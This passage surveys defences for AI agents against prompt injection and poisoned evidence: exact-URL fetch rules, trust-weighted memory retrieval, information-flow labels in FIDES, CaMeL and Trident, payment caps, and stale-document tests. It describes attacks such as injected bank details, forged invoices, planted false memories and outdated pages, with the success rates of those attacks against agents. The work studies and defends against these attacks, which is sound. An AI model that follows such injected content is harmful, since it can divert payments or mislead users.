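1. A crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
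2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent can fetch it.
4. If it is missing, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The link then opens only if the user chooses to open it.

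The protection comes from the crawler's independence. If an attacker gets an agent to add a user's email address to a link, the crawler is very unlikely to have seen the resulting URL, even on a famous site. A list of approved domains would allow the same request if the site were on the list.

OpenAI guarantees only that the rule prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It says the rule does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that the site won't try to manipulate the user, that the page contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in general. The false Python documentation that charged AI agents $3 was a public page, so an agent could have opened it under this rule without warning.

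Even this narrow guarantee has gaps. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a security researcher who reported the original weakness to OpenAI in 2023 points out that an agent's choice among public pages can reveal a little information to whoever runs them. Preventing the agent from requesting the same address repeatedly in one session would reduce this leak. The researcher also believes that the system accepts any address the user types into the chat. The rule protects only the products that apply it, and an earlier version was missing from OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps.

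The trust grant covers one exact address and permits only automatic fetching. For that use, it can safely last a long time, because an address that was public independently of a conversation contains no secrets from that conversation, even if the page has since changed or a stranger has bought the domain. The grant would not help in deciding whether a price on the page is still correct.

### Distrusting a whole channel

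If approving whole sites is too generous, a cautious operator might instead distrust everything from outside. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested such a policy on Aegis, an open-source memory system for AI agents. Aegis labels each saved item by the channel it came through, regardless of whether the item is true. The user's messages are "internal", while web content, tool output and text from other agents are "untrusted".

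The experiment used LongMemEval, a benchmark that hides the facts needed for each question in about 50 past chat sessions. For each question, Aegis retrieved 15 saved items and passed them to a model, which had to answer from those items or decline. Accuracy on 120 questions was 0.850. Karunanidhi then had another model write three short exchanges for each question, all containing the same wrong answer in wording close to the question's. One set gave 15 as the number of Spotify playlists for a user who had 20. Adding these 360 exchanges, which contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the memory, reduced accuracy to 0.300.

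False items filled three of the fifteen places in the retrieved material (20%), so every false exchange about a question reached the model. Aegis also screens items before it saves them, but the screen rejected none of the 360. No screen can tell from the text alone whether someone has 15 playlists or 20, but in its best configuration this one caught 83.2% of a set of injected instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences containing suspicious words.

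The remaining defence was to rank untrusted items lower at retrieval. Aegis gives each saved item $m$ a score for a question $q$:

$$\text{score}(m)=w_s\,\text{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)+\cdots$$

The similarity term measures how closely the item matches the question in meaning. The trust value $\tau$ is 0 for untrusted items and 0.7 for internal ones, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ set how much each term counts. The remaining terms cover factors such as age. If these are equal, an untrusted item outranks an internal one only when its lead in similarity, $\Delta$, is large enough to overcome the trust penalty:

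$$w_s\Delta>0.7\,w_t\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\Delta>\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Because the false items copied the wording of the questions, they led the genuine evidence by 0.32.

| | Weights shipped with Aegis | Stronger trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity weight $w_s$ | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Trust weight $w_t$ | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Penalty for an untrusted item | 0.105 | 0.245 |
| Lead needed to overcome it | 0.175 | 0.544 |
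| Score gained from a lead of 0.32 | 0.192 | 0.144 |
| Net result for the false item | Ahead by 0.087 | Behind by 0.101 |

The shipped weights raised accuracy only to 0.317, which is statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy with no defence. Karunanidhi admits choosing them by intuition. The stronger trust weight raised accuracy to 0.475, but false items still made up 8.8% of the retrieved material. An item that ranks below the best evidence can still take one of the other fourteen places.

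In a second test, Karunanidhi labelled nearly a fifth of the memory as untrusted although it was harmless, and added the same false statements. The stronger weight then raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This result overstates the policy's benefit because none of the harmless material contained an answer, so Aegis could exclude it along with the false items and remove distractions without losing anything useful.

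The policy failed when the evidence was untrusted. Karunanidhi labelled the exchanges that contained the answers as untrusted and added no false statements. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust weighting to 0.0417 (five correct answers out of 120) with the stronger weight. None of the evidence reached the model for any question, because an untrusted item needed a similarity 0.544 higher than an internal item's to outrank it. Evidence with a similarity of 0.8, for example, would rank below any internal item above 0.256, and each question's memory held about 250 exchanges to fill the fifteen places. The model declined to answer in 96.2% of cases, which is safer than inventing an answer but rarely helps the user.

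An assistant that buys software would often be in this position, because the vendor's current price comes from the web. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the share of necessary evidence that arrives through untrusted channels, so if that share is 10%, the system can no longer answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. For an assistant that mainly reads web pages, that share could be far higher.

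All these results come from one system, tested by its developer, with one similarity model and one answering model. The attack was a single, unrefined attempt, and a determined attacker could do more damage. Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight would work, because an attacker's lead in similarity is about as large as the normal differences between items. A weight that stops the attacker would therefore also exclude honest untrusted content. This is plausible, but the experiments covered only two settings, and a similarity model that separated relevant from irrelevant items more sharply might make a workable weight possible.

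Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the retrieved items may be untrusted and reserving some places for them, but has not built or tested this. Judging by the attack's results, a limit would probably not be enough. A limit of 20% would have admitted all three false items for every question, and a limit of one would have admitted the untrusted item that best matched the question, which in this attack was always false. Reserved places would keep web evidence available, but the system would still need a way to choose among the untrusted items. For the accounting program, the firm could use endorsement, a deliberate exception that lets the assistant treat one checked price as trusted while the rest of the vendor's page stays untrusted.

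## Limiting trust to a particular use

After the firm endorses the vendor's price, it still has to decide what the assistant may do with it. The assistant can safely report a price to the office manager even when paying it automatically would be risky. An endorsement that doesn't specify a use would allow the assistant to do both.

Trust is purpose-limited when a grant lists the permitted uses, written $U$, and the system refuses all others, however reliable the content looks. For example, OpenAI's exact-address rule permits only fetching.

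A program can enforce the list only if each entry names an action, the part of the action that the content may affect, and the values allowed for that part. An example is "In a payment to this vendor, set the amount, up to $500." An entry that says only "purchasing" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the page may also name the bank account.

### Informing an answer, supplying a value or choosing an action

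An agent acts by calling tools with arguments, the details a tool needs. For example, `pay(account, amount)` calls a payment tool with an account and an amount. Web content can inform an answer that a person reads before deciding what to do. It can supply the value of one argument in a call that someone has already chosen. Or it can determine which tool the agent calls, if any.

An assistant might use a vendor's page to report a price, to fill in the price on an order, or to get an installation command and run it. A false price in a report does harm only if somebody acts on it. A false price in an order can do only as much damage as the price field allows. But if the page's content determines which action the assistant takes, it can cause the assistant to do anything it has permission to do.

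But some arguments give their source much more control than others. Whoever supplies the account number for a payment decides who gets the money. An installation command is a single argument to a tool that runs commands, yet it can contain almost any action. The firm therefore has to set limits for each argument separately.

Under a purpose limit, a page can be allowed to supply the amount but not the account, no matter how relevant its text is. A lower trust score doesn't restrict a page this way because it applies to every use alike, and Karunanidhi's memory tests showed that enough relevance can outweigh it.

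Ordinary tool permissions control what an agent can do, but not what content led it to do so. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that run commands on a computer, points out that fetching a public web address is usually acceptable unless the address contains confidential data. Always allowing the site is therefore insecure, and always blocking it is too strict. Limiting the types of action has the same weakness. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found that in 14 of the attacks it classified (78%), the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user. For example, an assistant that pays invoices needs permission to pay, and that permission covers forged invoices as well as real ones.

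Telling the model to be careful leaves enforcement to the same model that reads the hostile text. Models have become much better at resisting such text. *Trident* (2026), a November paper on a defence of that name, tested agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack with no other protection. But on a harder benchmark by the same researchers, 12.9% of attacks on the model succeeded. If a firm wants a limit to hold even when the model makes a mistake, it has to enforce that limit in the ordinary program code around the model.

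### How labels follow untrusted data

Information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s, gives that code something to check. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a Microsoft system called FIDES. Each piece of data carries an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. When a program combines two pieces of data, it joins their labels:

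$$T\sqcup T=T,\qquad T\sqcup U=U,\qquad U\sqcup U=U$$

The result is therefore as untrusted as its least trusted input. Text written by a model likewise takes the joined label of everything the model read, because nobody can reliably tell which words in the input shaped the output.

For an order of accounting software, the process would run as follows:

1. The office manager asks the assistant to order the program. The request gets the label T.
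2. The assistant fetches the vendor's page, which gets the label U.
3. The harness adds the page to the model's input, so the input as a whole becomes U.
4. The model proposes an order, and the proposal inherits the label U.
5. Before placing the order, the harness checks the firm's policy. Orders require T, so it refuses.

The harness would refuse even if the page were accurate, because the label records who could have influenced the data, not whether the data is true.

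Operators set the starting trust labels and can label parts of a page separately. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested browsing agents on simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. They labelled users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted, and hid the posts from the model that planned the agent's actions. No attack succeeded, whereas attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of runs, depending on the model and site. The tasks suited the method because the agent only had to upvote a post or add a comment and never needed to read the hidden text.

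Most tasks do require reading. Once an untrusted page enters the model's input, every later proposal is untrusted too, even those unrelated to the page. *Trident* uses the established term "label creep" for this. Costa and colleagues measured its effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks. When they added labels and checks to a simple agent running on GPT-4o, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5% for banking and from 93.3% to 20.0% for Slack chat.

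FIDES reduces label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. The harness stores the text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can put that name in an argument, and the harness then substitutes the text and its label. The policy checks the choice of tool and each argument separately. For a chat message, it can require that only trusted data determine the recipient and the decision to send, while allowing untrusted text in the body. A web page can then supply part of the message without affecting who receives it.

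If a task requires reading the text, the planner passes the text to a quarantined model, a separate LLM with no tools. An injection can still make that model give a wrong answer, but the model has no way to send a payment.

### When an endorsement counts

Some tasks need untrusted data in a place that requires trusted data, and endorsement makes the exception. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define it exactly in the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for writing agents. Leaving out the part that deals with secrecy, the rule is

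$$\ell_{\text{result}}=pc\sqcup\ell_{\text{target}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{target}}$ is the label the program requests for the data, normally T. The program-counter label, $pc$, records whether untrusted data influenced the program's route to this step. Suppose the planner writes "fetch the price and endorse it" from the manager's request alone. Then $pc$ is T, the result is $T\sqcup T=T$, and the price becomes trusted. If something on the page caused the program to reach the endorsement, $pc$ is U and the result is $U\sqcup T=U$, so the endorsement runs but has no effect.

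For example, a page might contain a statement that it belongs to a verified supplier, along with new bank details. If a program endorses the details whenever it finds this statement, they remain untrusted, because the page's own text determined whether they were endorsed. The rule thus formalizes the principle that a page cannot issue its own trust grant. It also covers code that a model writes after reading an attacker's text.

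A chain of endorsements can get around this protection. If an earlier step has already endorsed the attacker's text, code built from that text counts as trusted and can make effective endorsements of its own. Garby and colleagues propose adding a permanent tag to every endorsed value and refusing to endorse anything that carries the tag. They have not formally characterised what this guarantees, but they have proved, using the proof checker Lean, that endorsing data cannot be used to leak secrets.

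Endorsement is the nearest formal counterpart to a purpose-limited grant, but it can be broader than one. Relabelling a value as trusted lets the agent use it in any argument that accepts trusted data, not only the intended one. This matters much more for an email than for a single number. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten jobs, each needing an action that requires trusted data. With their system, Prudentia, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if an attacker has hidden an eleventh job in the email and the user misses it, the agent can carry out that job too.

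A narrower method leaves the data labelled as untrusted but allows it in one argument, as FIDES does for the body of a message. Programmers can also enforce the limit with a programming language's types, which determine what data each function accepts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) does this for an agent that compiles bibliographies from DBLP, a database of publications. The function that fetches a record returns it in a sealed form that the agent cannot create itself, and the function that writes to the bibliography accepts only that form. The agent can write code to sort and filter records, but an automatic check rejects any program that tries to add an invented record.

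### CaMeL, FIDES and Trident

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, takes the strictest approach to planning. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after more than two years of "alarmingly little progress". As TechSpot describes it, a privileged model writes the plan as a program in restricted Python without seeing any raw emails or documents, and a quarantined model extracts data from them. The program's interpreter tracks where each value came from, and can block a sensitive action or ask the user to confirm it. A web page can therefore supply values for the plan but normally cannot add steps to it.

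Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on. No attack succeeded with the checks on, and very few did with them off, because 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain. A design that plans before it reads will therefore score well for security on this benchmark even if its checks on values are weak. The team also found faults in CaMeL's tracking; for example, its interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text.

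FIDES is more flexible because its planner can look inside a variable, but doing so makes the planner's input untrusted. Costa and colleagues gave the attacker knowledge of the available tools and averaged their results over five runs. The unprotected agent allowed 152 successful injections, while FIDES with checks allowed none after the team removed three cases that the benchmark had misjudged. When there was no attack, the unprotected agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42% for the simple agent with checks and 50% for FIDES with checks.

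The team labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the perfect security score depends partly on knowing where attacks would come from. A real operator wouldn't know this in advance.

Better planning recovers some of the lost tasks. Prudentia builds on FIDES by giving the planner the labels and policies that apply, so that it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. Kolluri and colleagues found that Prudentia, using the model o3-mini and no human help, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

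Neither CaMeL nor FIDES copes well when the plan itself depends on untrusted content. *Trident* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to deal with a caterer's email, which contains an invoice and several requests. The agent cannot know what to do until something has read the email. Trident divides the work among three models:

- The policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request, an administrator's general policy and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes before any model reads the email.
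- The data model reads the email but has no tools.
- The planner chooses the actions, but it learns about the email only through restricted answers, such as whether there is an invoice.

An ordinary program, the reference monitor, checks everything the three models produce. In the example, the rules allow one payment of up to $5,000 to a vendor on file. The amount in the email remains untrusted, but the rules accept it if it is within that limit. The account number must come from the firm's vendor record. If an attacker adds a line to the email about new bank details, the monitor rejects the new account even if the planner proposes it.

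The monitor refuses actions that break the administrator's policy. If the policy permits an action that is outside the task's rules, the monitor allows it when all of its inputs are trusted and otherwise asks the user for approval.

To test this, the researchers built ReplanInject, which has 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. They paired each task with every combination of two attacker goals and four injection styles, for 360 attacked runs, and repeated the set three times. They also reran the earlier systems. The results below are for GPT-4.1.

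| Design | AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | ReplanInject tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.5% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 42.3% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| FIDES, without approvals | 25.8% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, every request approved | 50.5% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident, every request approved | 68.0% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL's low score shows that strict rules can prevent a system from completing its tasks. With GPT-4.1, it completed 116 of its 1,215 ReplanInject runs. In 574 others, its policy blocked an action that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the action depended on untrusted data.

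Approving every request is the worst case for security. If users rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no ReplanInject attack succeeded against Trident or against FIDES with approvals. Results with real users would fall between these two cases. On AgentDojo, one of 909 attacks succeeded against Trident without such a request, on one of the four models, because the administrator's policy allowed any task to visit a web page.

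Some of Trident's advantage over CaMeL comes from the user's help, since a blocked action ended a CaMeL run. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed more attacked ReplanInject runs than Trident (75.2% versus 64.4%), although it asked for approval more often. The team read 48 of Trident's failed runs and found only one in which the planner had needed the hidden text. In most of the others, a model had made a mistake or stopped early, so better models may complete many of the failed tasks without looser rules.

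### Why a number is safer than a sentence

An agent can safely use an untrusted answer if somebody has listed the possible answers in advance and can accept the result of each. This is realistic for a yes-or-no answer or a number within a range, but not for free text, which could contain an instruction that nobody anticipated.

Information theory gives a way to measure the difference. If an answer must be one of $n$ values, an attacker who controls it can make a choice worth at most

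$$\log_2 n\ \text{bits}$$

A yes-or-no answer carries 1 bit of information, and a choice among three vendors on file carries about 1.58 bits. A whole number from 0 to 500 has 501 possible values, so it carries just under 9 bits. By contrast, a typical ReplanInject injection has 428 characters. If each could be any of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, the text could carry about 2,800 bits.

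FIDES can record the type of an answer in its label, so that a policy accepts an untrusted yes or no where it would refuse untrusted text. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests, so their results are no evidence for it. *Trident* goes further and keeps a running total, because a planner that asks enough yes-or-no questions could reconstruct a whole sentence. The administrator sets one budget, $\beta$, for the information in answers and another, $\sigma$, for signals such as whether an action failed. The researchers proved that, with the user's decisions and the models' random choices held fixed, an attacker can select among at most

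$$2^{\beta+\sigma}$$

different sequences of visible actions and replies.

The guarantee is strong only if the budgets are small. In the ReplanInject tests, the typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits allow about 17 million sequences. The researchers set the budgets too high to take effect, and they credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's review.

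The number of bits also doesn't measure the harm they can do. One bit is enough to erase a database if the plan is "if the page reports corruption, delete everything". A ten-digit account number carries only about 33 bits, but an attacker needs only one particular number to steal a payment. Trident therefore treats email addresses and web addresses as free text, however short they are.

To restrict endorsement to a fixed list, Garby and colleagues have the program endorse a copy of the untrusted answer first, then compare the copy with the list. If the copy matches, the program keeps it. Otherwise it discards the copy and keeps the original, which is still untrusted. Checking the original first and endorsing it only if it matched would fail under the LLMbda rule, because the untrusted answer would then decide whether the endorsement took place.

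### An order with a cap

Suppose the office manager asks the assistant to order the accounting program for ten users, provided the total is no more than $500. The firm could divide the task like this:

| Part of the task | Where it comes from | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to order | The office manager | Total within the cap |
| Number of users | The office manager | Ten |
| Payee | The firm's vendor record | Nothing from the page |
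| Price per user | The vendor's page | A number that keeps the total at or below $500 |
| Installation command | Not permitted | None may run |

At the true price of $40 per user, the order costs $400. If the page falsely lists $48, the assistant pays $480 and the firm loses $80. If the page lists $60, the total is $600 and the harness blocks the order. The page affects whether the order goes ahead, but the manager has already accepted both outcomes.

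A cap on each order is not enough, because an assistant could place many orders that are each below it. The firm also needs a limit on their number, which means that the harness has to keep count. With a cap of $k$ per order, at most $n$ orders a day, and a false price in use for $d$ days, the most the firm can spend on the basis of that price is

$$L_{\max}=k\times n\times d$$

With a cap of $500 per order and three orders a day, a false price can cost at most $1,500 a day. If nobody noticed the error during a 30-day grant, the loss could reach $45,000, so an earlier expiry also limits the loss.

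The actual loss would usually be smaller, since the firm still receives the software. Because the payee restriction sends the money to the vendor on file, the vendor can refund an overpayment, and an outsider who altered the page would receive none of it. The firm could also require the total to be within 10% of its last invoice. If that invoice was for $400, the firm could overpay by at most $40 per order, or $120 a day, but the assistant would have to stop and ask whenever the vendor raised its price by more than 10%.

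The arithmetic depends on what the harness counts. Trident limits the number of calls in a single task, so a firm that wants a daily limit would need a counter that runs across tasks and covers every assistant that can place orders. The cap also has to apply to the whole commitment. If $40 is a monthly price per user and the order starts a one-year contract, ten users cost $4,800, even though the first payment is $400.

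### False values, unforeseen needs and useful instructions

A permitted value can still be false. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent, Randori, in 1,296 attacked runs, and two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent used the file as the user intended, so labels could have stopped these attacks only if a rule had barred the use of such files altogether.

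A purpose limit can still limit the harm from a false value, as the payment cap does for a false price. It protects much less when content informs an answer, because there is no payment to cap. *Trident* acknowledges that its defence does not stop a misleading summary. That may be acceptable for a software price, which the manager can check before ordering. But a reader may act on a medicine dose at once, so the system also needs evidence that the answer is true.

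Purposes are also hard to specify in advance because an administrator cannot foresee every request, and a policy broad enough to cover them all would be too broad for most. One solution is to have a model write a policy for each task. Conseca, a system from the 2025 paper *Contextual Agent Security*, does this using only trusted context, according to *Trident*. Trident's policy model follows the same principle, within the administrator's general limits.

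Restricting what the policy model reads makes a large difference. Progent, another defence, also has a model write a policy for each task, but lets it revise the policy after seeing tool call results. An injection in those results can therefore widen the agent's permissions. *Trident* tested Progent with every revision approved, and between 7.0% and 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

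The same researchers tested how much Trident depends on careful work by an administrator. They replaced its hand-written general policies with generic ones that allowed all reading and required either a task rule or the user's approval for any change. With GPT-4.1, task completion under attack fell only from 54.2% to 52.5%. With every request approved, the share of successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8%. On this benchmark, useful limits did not require someone to foresee every task, though the team had written some of the planner's standard questions about documents.

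Randori leaves more to its planning model, which decides what to endorse when it writes the plan. Removing the ability to endorse reduced completed banking tasks from 36 of 48 to 30 with one model, and from 31 to 26 with another. These samples are small, but three of the tasks require the agent to act on an untrusted file and are impossible without endorsement. The planner may also endorse too much. Garby and colleagues admit that nothing in the basic system prevents this, and suggest checking each plan automatically before it runs.

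The hardest cases are tasks where the user wants the agent to follow instructions from the web. For a request like "do what this email says", no policy can always separate what the user wants from what an attacker has added. ReplanInject has three such tasks. When every request was approved, 13.9% to 27.8% of the attacks on them succeeded against Trident. In another 18 tasks, the user gave some guidance, but the choice of actions still depended on the content. Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of the runs of these tasks that were attacked.

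Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. For many jobs, the operator can offer a fixed set of actions and let the web content determine which one the agent takes. For example, a support page could lead the agent to restart a program or reinstall it, but could not add a third action.

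When an agent's actions can't be limited to a fixed set, the user must give permission. Garby and colleagues argue that a request to pay the bill in a named file authorises the agent to trust that file's contents. The request identifies the source and the purpose, but it doesn't protect a user who doesn't know that someone else can edit the file. It is safest to show the user the exact action and ask for approval before it happens, although people who get many of these prompts tend to stop reading them.

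For the accounting program, the firm could keep a short list of approved installers and their commands, and let the assistant use the vendor's page only to identify which installer the program needs. If that installer is not on the list, the assistant can show the page's command to the office manager or whoever looks after the firm's computers, and wait for them to add the installer.

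## When a document stops being valid evidence

A web page can become wrong without anyone changing it. Under the Chevron doctrine, US courts deferred for four decades to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in June 2024. A law firm's guide that explained it correctly in 2019 may still be at the same address, under the same owner, with a cryptographic hash that matches the original, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it today.

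Medical advice can lapse in the same way. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives the example of beta-blockers, which doctors once prescribed routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. Official guidance has since moved away from this, but the old pages are genuine.

### Four dates

Suppose the law firm wrote its guide in March 2019 and corrected a misspelt name in May 2023, and an assistant fetched the page this morning. The guide then has four dates.

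| Date | For this guide | What the assistant can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Written | March 2019 | The original text cannot reflect later events |
| Last edited | May 2023 | Somebody changed something, perhaps only a name |
| Last checked | This morning | The page still has this text |
| Ceased to apply | June 2024 | The guide no longer describes current law |

The page may give the first two dates, and the system's log gives the third. The fourth depends on an event in a courtroom, which the page and the log may not record.

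The guide still answers some questions correctly, such as how courts treated agencies in 2015. If its validity period runs from $a$ to $b$, it can support an answer about date $\tau$ only if

$$a \le \tau < b$$

The operator chooses $e$, the time a trust grant ends, but not $b$, the time the document stops being valid evidence about the present. If $e$ is later than $b$, the system can rely on a lapsed document when answering questions about the present.

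Even the simpler dates are unreliable on the web. Researchers who test forecasting systems on past events often use a search engine's date filter to hide pages from after a cutoff date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that for 71% of questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page that passed the filter contained major information from after the cutoff. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches through 2023. The paper also describes a page that gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023, so checking the stated date too would not have caught it.

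### Outdated evidence against a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model that already knows the current rule ignores an outdated page. They used 317 reversals, cases in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. They verified 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each case has a question, the current and superseded answers, and a piece of dated evidence for each answer.

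They count an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without any document and stopped being right after reading the outdated one. For model $m$, let $E_m$ be the set of questions it answers correctly unaided, and let $W_m$ be those among them that it no longer answers correctly after reading the outdated document. The poisoning rate is

$$P_m=\frac{|W_m|}{|E_m|}$$

Questions that the model got wrong anyway don't count, so the rate measures only the harm done by the document.

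In the mildest version, the prompt gave the document's year and recommendation without telling the model to follow it. On medical questions, this poisoned 30% of the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and 37% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, two small open-weight models. When the prompt also told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. These rates come from only 53 and 51 questions, but the effect of the instruction is too large to be due to chance.

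The team then ran larger models and the other subjects, with the instruction in place and the document labelled "most current".

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Neither a model's size nor its knowledge consistently protected it from outdated documents. In a stress test, GPT-5.5 answered between 92% and 100% of the questions in each subject correctly on its own, yet one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It lost a much smaller share of its correct answers in law (12 of 46), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though the last two samples are too small to support firm conclusions.

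An operator could delete the instruction to follow documents, but it is there so that retrieved documents can make up for models' weaker knowledge of recent changes. All 12 models in a separate medical test scored lower on recent reversals than on long-settled ones. Ahmed and colleagues found that six open-weight models followed good evidence as well as bad. Given current evidence and the same instruction, the models corrected 97–100% of the medical answers they had got wrong unaided, and no correct answer became wrong.

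Asking a model to judge the evidence first doesn't solve this. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations "superseded", but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. When it was instructed in separate prompts to follow the evidence, 35 of its 53 correct answers still became wrong, even though it had labelled all of those documents superseded.

The test documents contained little more than a year and a recommendation. A real guideline page has more clues to its age but also more text to make it persuasive, so the rates could be higher or lower in practice.

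### Why a date is not enough

Outdated and current documents recommend different things, so comparing them can't show whether a model is responding to the date or to the recommendation. Ahmed and colleagues separated the two using 50 cases where advice was reversed and an official source clearly established when the old advice ended. They gave the model the same old evidence twice, with the same question and the same two answer options, and changed only the evaluation date, the day on which the model was supposed to be answering. The evidence was still valid on one date and had lapsed by the other.

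A model that tracks validity should choose the old answer on the first date and the new answer on the second. The researchers measured this as

$$G_m=R_m(\text{valid})-R_m(\text{lapsed})$$

where $R_m$ is the share of questions on which the model chooses the old answer. A perfect score is 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. They repeated the test with the end of validity stated, either in a sentence or in a small table.

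| Model | Dates only | End stated in a sentence | End stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. With a stated end, Qwen switched in all 50 cases, whether the end was given in a sentence or a table. Llama switched in 47 cases with the sentence and all 50 with the table.

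A model given advice from 2015 and a question from 2025 has to recall or guess that the advice changed in between. If the prompt includes the end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Experiments inside the two larger models are consistent with such a comparison. When the researchers copied the internal state that represented the evaluation date from one prompt into another, the model's preferred answer changed accordingly. Copying the state around the document's own date had almost no effect. Some of the components involved also helped with ordinary number comparisons.

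The smaller models mostly failed to switch away from an expired document when they had to apply its stated end date themselves. Ordinary code can compare two dates without error, so the firm's harness can store the end date and withhold the document afterwards, which prevents even these models from following it. If the operator wants the model to see old documents, for example to answer questions about the past, the prompt should at least state when each one stopped applying.

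The controlled test covered only four models from two families, none of them recent. It used cases with a clear end and offered only two answers. Real rules are harder because the end date is usually in another document. An amendment states when it replaces an older rule, but the older text stays unchanged.

*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) tested AI models with 3,050 questions about 644 official customs documents from Bangladesh. Nine models wrote free-text answers to most of them. With the correct source documents in the prompt, the best model averaged 68.5% across eight kinds of task. The best score was 88.0% for finding a value in a single named document, but 75.3% when the model had to work out which of several versions was in force on a given date. When the prompt also contained a confident statement of the wrong version, no model exceeded 27.6%.

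The scoring was strict, since a wrong date could reduce an answer's score to zero, and the documents mixed Bangla and English and used two calendars. Even so, giving a model both the old rule and its amendment did not ensure that it would apply the right one. A person or program has to read the amendment and attach the end date to the older rule before a question arrives.

### When the date of the last check misleads

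The date of the last check belongs in the system's log, because some models mistake it for evidence about the content. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with its revision date and the date a system had supposedly collected it. For example, an August 2024 version put the ice hockey player Jordan Harris in the Columbus Blue Jackets, and a July 2025 version put him in the Boston Bruins. They asked the models for Harris's team on 16 July 2025, a date after both revisions.

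The researchers then swapped only the collection dates. In one arrangement the newer version had the collection date 16 July and the older one 17 July, and in the other the dates were reversed. Fetching an old version later does not update it, so the swap should not matter. But across 595 pages, giving the older version the date in the question reduced the accuracy of five open-weight models by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. On another 128 pages, models explicitly told not to choose by collection time still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points.

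Newer models did much better, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 losing at most 2.3 points on the same 128 pages. The large losses in the open models occurred only when the collection dates were close to the date in the question. The researchers had assigned those dates themselves, so the figures do not estimate how often a live system would fail. The test also gave the models both versions with their revision dates, so it does not show how the newest models would treat a single outdated page with no end date.

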